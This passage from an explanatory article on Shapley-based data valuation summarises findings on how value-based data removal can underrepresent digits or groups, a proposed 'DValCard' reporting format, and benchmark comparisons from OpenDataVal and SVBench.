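Naggita and LaChance used Gradient Shapley to value 1,600 handwritten digits, about 160 of each. Removing the lowest-valued fifth nearly eliminated the 5s, leaving about three (0.2% of the remaining data), and reduced the 4s to 3.3%. The model was less accurate after the removal. The validation digits came from the same balanced collection, so a balanced validation set doesn't guarantee that the selected data will be balanced.

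Groups of people can be undervalued in the same way. In the contraceptive survey, people with many children were rare and often had low truncated Monte Carlo values. In a German credit dataset, removing applicants with low values under either Shapley method tended to reduce the share of women and usually did not make the model's error rates more equal between the sexes.

Naggita and LaChance argue that these problems make such values unsuitable for setting prices. A buyer who controls the preprocessing could choose a version that lowers the payments, and sellers have to hand over their data before they learn the price. Naggita and LaChance suggest that setting prices in advance, independently of any model, may often be fairer. That would prevent such manipulation, but the prices would no longer reflect how much each person's data helped.

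For other uses, they recommend publishing a "DValCard" with six sections:

- an introduction with the card's authors and date
- a flowchart showing when the valuation took place
- the data being valued and how the team preprocessed them
- the valuation method, learning algorithm, performance metric and evaluation data
- the distribution of the values, and which instances the team kept or removed
- intended uses, ethical and legal issues, computing resources and recommendations

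Naggita and LaChance also encourage teams to report performance before and after using the values. Their sample card covers the digits experiment and advises against using those values to select training data. A card like this would let outsiders spot the missing 5s, but it wouldn't show which preprocessing method or metric is right. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to persuade people to adopt the cards.

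### Where Shapley methods win and lose

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, compared 11 valuation methods on nine datasets, using 1,000 training instances from each. They tested whether the methods could find wrong labels and noisy features. They also drew removal curves, taking out the highest-valued instances first, and built up training sets from the lowest-valued instances to see how long accuracy stayed low. The table gives their overall ratings for eight of the methods, compared with random values:

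| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removing the best first | Adding the worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |
| Data Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Nearest-neighbour Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Beta Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Data Banzhaf | no better | no better | better | better |
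| DVRL | better | no better | better | much better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |

Data-OOB trains many models on random samples of the data and checks how often the models trained without an instance predict its label. LAVA compares the training and validation data without training a model.

The three successful Shapley methods performed well across tasks, but specialised methods were better at finding errors. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, with 20% of the labels flipped, the F1 score for finding them was 0.65 for Data-OOB, 0.53 for nearest-neighbour Shapley and 0.29 for random values. But Data-OOB was poor at identifying the most helpful instances, and removing its highest-valued instances often hurt the model less than removing random ones.

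The removal and addition tests probably make the Shapley methods look better than they are, because 20% of the labels were wrong, and selection by value works best on data of mixed quality. Data Banzhaf and Data-OOB also trained only 1,000 models each, while Data Shapley trained many models for each of at least 300 random orders. Data Banzhaf's weak results may partly reflect the smaller number of models. The tests also used logistic regression, which has little training noise, so Data Banzhaf's resistance to that noise was little help.

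Lin and colleagues built a separate framework, SVBench, to compare ways of estimating Shapley values. The multilinear extension was generally the fastest. It samples coalitions using the probability t described above and averages over t from 0 to 1. It was usually more accurate than sampling random orders with the same stopping rule. Group testing and two other methods often took longer because they also had to solve an optimisation problem.

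Lin and colleagues also tested whether a player's value predicts the effect of adding that player to an empty training set or removing it from the full one. Even exact values didn't predict this reliably, either for individual instances or for whole datasets. They suggest this is because a player's contribution varies so much from one coalition to another. For instances in the Wind dataset, the average contributions were between 0.06 and 1.43 points of accuracy, while the variances they report correspond to standard deviations of 3.4 to 4.2 points.

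These results are compatible with the good removal curves in OpenDataVal, because removing hundreds of instances averages out much of the variation. A hospital deciding whether to keep one other hospital's dataset has only one value to rely on, so the variation doesn't average out. It would learn more by training the model several times with that dataset and several times without it.
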